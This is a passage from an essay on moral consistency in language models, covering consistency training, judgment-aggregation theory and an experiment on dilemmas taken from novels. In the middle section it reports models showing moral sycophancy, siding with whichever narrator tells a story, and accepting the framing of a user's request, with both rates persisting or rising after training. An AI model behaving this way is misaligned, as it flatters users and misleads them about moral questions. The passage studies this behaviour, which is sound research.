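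A model also has to decide what "suffer" and "such beings" cover in a written principle, and it may interpret them to fit the case verdicts it has already learned. Someone who read only the document would think the principle determined the verdict, and would miss that the learned verdicts had partly determined how the model understood the principle. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its constitution as intended.

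Principles can also conflict. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) discusses ranking them by what the philosopher John Rawls called lexical priority, under which a model must fully satisfy a higher principle before a lower one applies. A constitution ranked this way is a sequential procedure for the principles and a premise-based procedure for the cases.

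*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) uses separate lists of training principles and held-out principles, along with lists for medicine, finance and law. Testing on held-out principles is a good way to distinguish rule-following from memorisation, because a model that had only memorised verdicts would not be expected to follow a principle it had never seen.

### Starting from the strongest beliefs

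In Betz and Richardson's self-training, a model trains on its own continuations of sentences it strongly believes. This resembles a sequential procedure that takes the best-supported verdicts first. If the model's strength of belief matched the annotators' vote shares, it would most likely start by rejecting r (70 percent) and accepting p (66 percent), and conclude that q is false.

Unlike a true sequential procedure, self-training reconsiders verdicts it has already adopted. Each round changes the beliefs that supply the next round's prompts, and a belief that starts out strong can weaken if many texts contain arguments against it. Chance also affects which prompts the model gets. If repeated runs from the same starting model ended in different verdicts, that would show the path dependence typical of sequential procedures.

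Betz and Richardson describe self-training as a form of reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgments about cases can each be revised to fit the other. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies reflective equilibrium to language models and adds background theories, such as findings from psychology, that can count against even a strong intuition. On this view, a model should be able to revise q to fit r or r to fit q, whereas a premise-based procedure allows only revising r to fit q.

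*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* calls reflective equilibrium a useful analogy for training but points out that optimisation seeks a solution to a formally specified objective, while reflective equilibrium involves substantively revising principles and judgments. A person who gives up q to keep r is supposed to have thought about which is more credible, whereas training may eliminate q because it appeared in fewer prompts.

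### Rewarding better arguments

None of the experiments described so far measured whether a model's moral judgment improved as its answers became steadier. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, but they rewarded good arguments rather than consistency itself, hoping that a model that learned to argue better would also judge better.

The researchers took 156 dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky. A larger model had written each dilemma in a simplified form, and a logic program had confirmed that, in that form, either of two duties could be fulfilled but not both. The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which gave 780 prompts.

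For each prompt, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 (4B, with roughly 4 billion effective parameters) wrote eight answers. The same model then judged which answer in every pair was better argued, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a penalty for length.

The researchers then tested the model on material from outside the training set:

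- Presentation flips: how often a verdict on an ambiguous moral scenario changes when the options swap places.
- Moral sycophancy: how often the model sides with the narrator of an everyday conflict, whichever side is telling the story.
- Framing acceptance: how often it goes along with the assumptions in a user's request for advice.
- Fables: how often it picks the right moral from five options.

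They also tried the untrained model with four example answers in its prompt. Some examples were random, and others targeted the problem the benchmark measures.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four targeted examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
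| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training cut presentation flips by more than half, left sycophancy almost unchanged, and made the model slightly worse on the other two measures. The model also hedged much less and used "must" and "should" more often. It acknowledged the scenarios' ambiguity slightly more often than before, so these changes did not come from ignoring their difficulty.

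This kind of consistency is easy to produce with examples. Four targeted examples reduced flips more than training did, and so did random ones. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases with the targeted examples and in 81 percent with the random ones. With the targeted examples, it also called 32 of 587 easy scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 before.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent under reordering without becoming a better judge. For example, a model that called every act wrong would have no presentation flips. Irpan and colleagues similarly note that invariance training could make a model consistently unsafe. They avoided this by training only on prompts where the model's original behaviour was safe, but that requires someone to know which behaviour is safe, and no such filter exists for a divisive moral question.

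However, the paper's division between consistency and validity is less clear than its title suggests. The paper counts moral sycophancy as a failure of validity, but siding with each narrator in the same conflict is also a kind of inconsistency, though not always a contradiction, since the two accounts may give different evidence. So in part, the result is that one kind of consistency improved without the other. Even consistency under reordering didn't carry over from one task to another. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, its preferences changed with the order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent.

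The fables are the clearest evidence of worse judgment because they have a reference answer. The drop is a modest 3.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). Framing acceptance is harder to measure. The model scored its own answers, and a larger model that scored the same answers put the rate at 54.3 percent before training and 58.6 percent after. Both sets of scores show a rise, but they reflect very different criteria for what counts as framing acceptance.

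De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the nearest available premise, which is often the one in the user's prompt. If they are right, training for decisiveness could increase framing acceptance in general. They haven't tested this explanation, and they trained only one small model, once for each of three versions of the method. The other two versions, which used invented dilemmas or also trained the model's private reasoning, reduced flips about as much and were more sycophantic. A larger model, or one judged by a separate system, might behave differently.

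The reward never compares answers to connected questions, so this method has no close counterpart among the aggregation procedures. Before training, the model's answers to the ambiguous scenarios depended on order. Training reduced that dependence, but the experiment does not show whether the model would keep its new verdicts if asked about the principle behind them.

### Changing the principle or changing the case

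Different procedures can produce the same verdicts, so a trained model's answers alone can't show which procedure it follows. A better test is to change one verdict and see which others change.

Researchers could make two copies of a model that accepts p, q and r, then fine-tune one to reject the principle q and the other to reject the case verdict r. They would then continue the consistency training they want to study, leaving each copy's altered proposition out of any new examples. Afterward, they would ask each copy about p, q and r, each in a separate conversation.

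| Procedure | After the model learns to reject q | After the model learns to reject r |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | r stays accepted | p and q stay accepted |
| Premise-based | r changes to rejected | p and q stay accepted, and r returns |
| Distance-based, or sequential with the best-supported first | r changes, or q returns if it is the weaker verdict | The weakest of the three verdicts gives way |

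If the researchers make the new verdict against r much firmer than the acceptance of p and q, a distance-based method should drop one of the premises, whereas a premise-based method should keep both, however firm the verdict on r is. The best sign of a premise-based procedure is therefore that the model keeps a principle despite a stronger conflicting verdict on a case.

The test also has to include p, because a consistent model that rejects r must give up p or q. It might well give up p, for example by deciding that animals don't suffer in the relevant way. A researcher who asked only about q would then see no change and wrongly conclude that principles take priority. Logic alone also makes the effect on q look weaker than the effect on r, because a model that rejects q must reject r, while a model that rejects r can keep q by rejecting p.

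The distance-based and sequential procedures agree on this example, so telling them apart takes another step. Researchers could add more wordings of p and q to the training set, which should affect the outcome only if the method is distance-based. They should run the whole test on many topics, with some unrelated principles as controls, because fine-tuning can shift a model's answers for reasons other than logic.

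A few existing experiments come close. Mitchell and colleagues' bonus for implied statements changes the method rather than a verdict, and in the example of the 20 cases it changes the verdicts on cases to fit the principles. They also used ConCoRD to update a model's answers when it received new information, though the questions were factual.

Wen and colleagues started their search with labels that were all wrong, to see whether the mistakes would spread. On the questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early labels. A strict sequential procedure would instead have kept the first verdicts and adjusted everything else to fit. But the wrong labels were on individual claims, and the experiment didn't include general principles that implied those claims.

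The closest experiment is Betz and Richardson's follow-up, in which self-training models accepted a sentence that contradicted their authors' shared ranking and then adjusted related beliefs. This shows that a change to one belief can spread through the rest, but not whether principles or cases take priority, because every sentence in the experiment compared two players.

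## Whether a model of many people's judgments ought to be consistent

Consistency training assumes that a model's verdicts ought to be consistent with one another. Philip Pettit has argued that the verdicts of committees, courts and political parties must be too, even if this means overruling most of their members. It is less clear whether his argument applies to a language model, which answers thousands of people separately and learned from authors who never agreed to form a group.

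### The case for collective reason

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of a party that votes on questions as they come up. In March it decides not to raise taxes, and in June it decides to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on other things too. Suppose it has three members:

| Member | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
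|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, reduce it |
| B | No | No, reduce it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable budget, but the party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes. Pettit says this would make the party a laughing-stock.

Pettit's general argument starts from groups that pursue a common purpose. Such a group has to make judgments about how to act, and over time these form a public record. Eventually, its past judgments will logically settle a new question. If members simply vote on that question, the group may contradict itself, and then it can't pursue its purpose effectively or convince anyone that it is trying to. The group therefore has to keep its collective judgments consistent, which he calls collectivizing reason.

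This doesn't commit the group to a premise-based procedure, since the party could drop its tax pledge instead. But Pettit thinks nobody would take a group seriously if it always abandoned old commitments to suit the latest vote, so past judgments will usually serve as premises. He also accepts that a group may occasionally choose to tolerate an inconsistency.

In an earlier paper, *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) argues that people can only challenge a decision effectively if it depends on the reasons given for it. He imagines a person with an economic, an ecological and a social self, who vote on whether to buy a Volvo. Two selves want a car and two think a Volvo is the best car to buy, but only one holds both views, so the majority votes against buying it. When asked for reasons, this person would defend views that support buying the Volvo. Pettit says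 such a person, or a group that works this way, is not "conversable", because an outsider could win every argument about the reasons without affecting the decision.

A group that acts over time also has to respond sensibly to new information. Suppose new research convinces all 100 annotators of p (animals can suffer in the way that matters morally). The 34 who accepted only q (killing such beings for food is wrong) keep that view, so they now accept r (killing animals for food is wrong) as well. Support for r rises from 30 to 64, and the majority accepts it. But if the group had already combined its judgments by majority or distance-based voting, it would have accepted p before the research, so it would have nothing to revise and would go on rejecting r.

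In *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2022) prove that this problem affects every procedure that applies one threshold below unanimity to all propositions, if the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions. They assume that people and groups accept what they learn, change nothing if they already accepted it, and remain complete and consistent if they were so before. Premise-based procedures can avoid the problem if revision also starts from the premises. In the example, such a procedure accepts r both before and after the research. Dietrich and List see their result as support for List and Pettit's earlier claim that a group can hardly become a rational agent just by combining its members' attitudes, without any deliberation of its own.

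### Separate users and separate conversations

List contrasts an expert panel, which has a procedure for reaching joint judgments, with a random crowd of pedestrians, which doesn't. People who write web text are more like the pedestrians. They share no purpose, so Pettit's argument gives them no reason to be consistent as a group. But users put their questions to the model, which a developer built for a purpose, so the argument has to be about the model.

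Whether the model has earlier judgments it should be consistent with depends on how people use it. In a new conversation, a model without memory has no access to what it told other users. Pettit's argument is strongest within a single conversation, where the whole record is available. A user who has just read the model's case for p and q can reasonably ask why it rejects r.

The harm from an inconsistency also depends on whether anyone has to act on the answers together. If three strangers ask about p, q and r and never share their answers, the inconsistency may do no harm. But suppose three nurses in the same hospital each ask which of two patients a doctor should treat first, and the model answers x before y, y before z, and z before x. The doctor could follow any one of these answers, but no order of treatment satisfies all three.

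Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, defend a similar distinction for degrees of belief. They start from David Christensen's observation that groups can suffer when their members' beliefs don't cohere, although this doesn't generally make disagreement between two people irrational. They argue that there is also no general rational pressure for one person's beliefs to cohere over time, only in particular cases. If separate conversations are like separate times or people, the nurses are one of the cases where coherence matters.

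Pettit himself makes an exception for very large groups, such as an electorate, because their members rarely agree on which considerations are relevant. People who write on the web are at least as divided. However, the exception concerns only what is feasible, and a developer can train a model to be consistent without getting those writers to agree on anything.

### Reporting what people think

A model could also answer moral questions by reporting what most people think about each one, without claiming that these majority opinions form a single view. Pettit discusses Anthony Quinton, who held that when we talk about a group's beliefs, we just mean the beliefs of all or most of its members. Pettit rejects this account for groups that reason collectively, but it suits a model that only summarises what people think.

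The statements "most annotators accept p", "most accept q" and "most reject r" are all true. The contradiction appears only if the model leaves out "most annotators" and presents the three opinions as its own. A good summary would also mention that only 30 annotators accept both p and q, because readers would otherwise find the three majorities confusing.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues provide a suitable test for such a model in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026). They collected 1,618 real moral dilemmas and the distribution of people's judgments on each, and found that models reproduced human judgments only where consensus was high. The test compares judgments one dilemma at a time, so it wouldn't detect contradictions between majority judgments on different dilemmas, but a summary of opinion doesn't have to avoid those.

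Users often want to know what they should do, and a list of majority judgments can't tell them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard. They object that different ways of combining people's judgments produce different standards, and that the combined judgments may well be inconsistent.

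They would rather have a reasonable model, meaning one that keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. People can then predict how it will respond to reasons, which is close to what Pettit means by conversable. Consistency is only one part of being reasonable, and as the experiment with dilemmas from novels showed, a model can become more consistent without judging better.

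Hedden (2019), in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, argues that a group's attitudes should depend on the group's reasons, which for factual beliefs means its evidence, and questions whether they should depend on its members' attitudes at all. A model that followed this advice would judge p from the evidence about animal minds and q from the arguments about killing, then derive r. It wouldn't aggregate people's judgments, so the impossibility theorems wouldn't apply. This works best for p. Many philosophers treat people's considered moral judgments as evidence about claims like q, so the model might end up aggregating those judgments after all.

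### A standard weaker than consistency

Even a sensible individual can have inconsistent beliefs. In the preface paradox, an author believes every statement in her book but, knowing she is fallible, also believes that the book contains a mistake. In *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, Briggs, Cariani, Easwaran and Fitelson therefore propose a weaker requirement than consistency.

Their standard compares sets of yes/no judgments by the number of errors each would contain. A set is incoherent if some other set of judgments on the same propositions would contain no more errors, whatever the truth turned out to be, and fewer in at least one possible case. The table counts the errors for the annotators' three propositions.

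| Judgments | If all three are true | If only p is true | If only q is true | If none is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept p and q, reject r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Accept all three | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Accept only p | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Accept only q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reject all three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reject p, accept q and r | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The majority verdicts, in the top row, always contain at least one error. But every alternative, including the two sets that the table leaves out, does worse than the majority verdicts in at least one column, so they are coherent by this standard. The bottom row is incoherent because the top row never does worse than it and does better if only p is true. The standard thus allows the discursive dilemma but forbids accepting r while rejecting one of its premises.

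If there are no ties, the majority verdicts of consistent people always pass this test. Each annotator's position describes one way things could be, so if another set of verdicts never contained more errors than the majority verdicts, it would have no more total disagreements with the annotators. No such set exists here, because the majority verdicts have 100 disagreements and any other set has at least 128.

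This guarantee can fail if the people meet only the weaker standard. According to Fitelson (2013), the four philosophers also proved an impossibility result showing that more complex versions of the doctrinal paradox can arise under that standard. For example, suppose four detectives know that at most two of four suspects took part in a theft. Each detective accuses three suspects and clears a different one. Every detective's verdicts are inconsistent but meet the weaker standard. The majority accuses all four suspects, each by three votes to one. These majority verdicts fail the standard because clearing everyone would never produce more errors and would produce fewer if fewer than two suspects were guilty.

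The test also has to treat two wordings of a claim as one proposition. Otherwise a model that accepted a claim in one wording and rejected it in another would pass, because it would make exactly one error whether the claim was true or false.

By the weaker standard, the majority verdicts on p, q and r can be a reasonable set of guesses, but that doesn't make them a good basis for an argument. A user who accepts p and q on the model's advice and draws the obvious conclusion will arrive at a claim that contradicts another of the model's verdicts. So a model can meet this standard without being conversable in Pettit's sense. The standard also assumes that moral claims are true or false, and it gives every error the same weight.

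### Several consistent sets of commitments

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that moral pluralism requires a new standard for AI systems that people use around the world. On this view, a model with many different users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at the same time.

The annotators hold three consistent positions (accept everything, accept only p, accept only q), and a model could learn all three and use one of them throughout each conversation. The majority verdicts, by contrast, form an inconsistent fourth position that no annotator holds.

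A model that chose among the three positions in proportion to their supporters would accept p in 66 percent of conversations, and so would a model that drew each answer separately. A researcher who asked one question per conversation might therefore not notice the difference. Asking all three questions in the same conversation would reveal it, because only the model that drew each answer separately would ever contradict itself. Existing models don't appear to choose among several consistent sets of judgments, at least when they compare wrongs, since most of the answers that Wasson and colleagues collected fitted no mixture of consistent rankings.

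Users would also need a way to choose a set. Snoswell and colleagues call this steerability, the ability to adjust a model's moral outlook when using it, for instance through a prompt. Only 13 of the 69 papers in their survey tested it.

Parallel sets of commitments are less useful when people need a shared decision. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of why a model's moral competence matters. If two sets of commitments favour different patients for a kidney, the hospital can still give it to only one of them.

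John Rawls looked for a way to settle shared questions of justice despite such disagreement. He hoped that people with incompatible but reasonable moral doctrines could all accept the same political conception of justice, each for their own reasons (Lohse 2023, *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*). The claims shared by all the sets are consistent with one another, because each set is consistent. But the annotators' three positions share only the claims that at least one of p and q is true and that r is true exactly when both are, and these don't settle whether a school should serve meat.

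Rawls also assumed that each doctrine must support the shared conception, not merely be compatible with it. Lohse's simulations fit this assumption, but he considers them too idealised to settle the question.

### A rule that nobody chose

A group can abandon collective rationality, as Pettit's party would if it decided to live with its contradictory promises. A model trained on many people's judgments doesn't abandon it, because a training objective that scores each answer separately never required the answers to be consistent with each other. The people who made those judgments didn't choose inconsistency either.

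The diagnosis can still correctly describe a rule. List and Pettit's theorem is about functions from individual judgments to collective ones, whether a committee adopted them or training produced them.

This description implies not only that the model contradicts itself, but also that it pools judgments one proposition at a time. A bias towards "no" could produce the same three answers without any pooling.

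Real training also scores a model on predicting each piece of text from what comes before it, so an essay that asserts p and q and concludes r teaches the model to accept r after accepting p and q. Training on consistent authors therefore rewards some consistency within a text, but not between texts. If this carries over to use, models should contradict themselves less within a conversation than between conversations.

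Developers who know about the discursive dilemma and still reward answers one at a time have chosen to accept the risk of inconsistency, even if the model hasn't abandoned any commitment to consistency.

### Moral conflict and contradiction

Two duties can conflict without contradicting each other. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral dilemmas and consistency* (1980) that moral dilemmas are real but don't show that a person's principles are inconsistent. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, she considered principles consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. Suppose you promise to attend Anna's wedding and Ben's wedding, and then Ben moves his to the same day as Anna's. You can't keep both promises, but the principle that people should keep their promises is consistent, because the weddings could have been on different days.

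The same is true of the principles behind Delphi's verdicts on the cat and the dog, since in some possible worlds nobody has to choose between the two animals. The three verdicts contradict each other only if at least one option must be permissible, so a researcher should check whether the model's answers reflect this assumption before counting the verdicts as an error. Otherwise, training the model to remove the supposed error could teach it to deny a real duty.

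Marcus's argument doesn't justify accepting p and q while rejecting r, because the link between them means there is no possible world in which p and q are true and r is false. It also doesn't justify a model calling the same act both wrong and not wrong.

Pooling can turn a moral conflict into a contradiction. Suppose that people disagree about the two weddings and about whether duties can ever conflict:

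| Share of people | You ought to go to Anna's | You ought to go to Ben's | Duties never conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | accept | accept | reject |
| One third | accept | reject | accept |
| One third | reject | accept | accept |
| Majority | accept | accept | accept |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts two conflicting duties and denies that duties can conflict. If a model learned these majority verdicts, a researcher who asked it only about the weddings would find a moral conflict and should not count it as an error. The contradiction would appear only if the researcher also asked whether duties can conflict.
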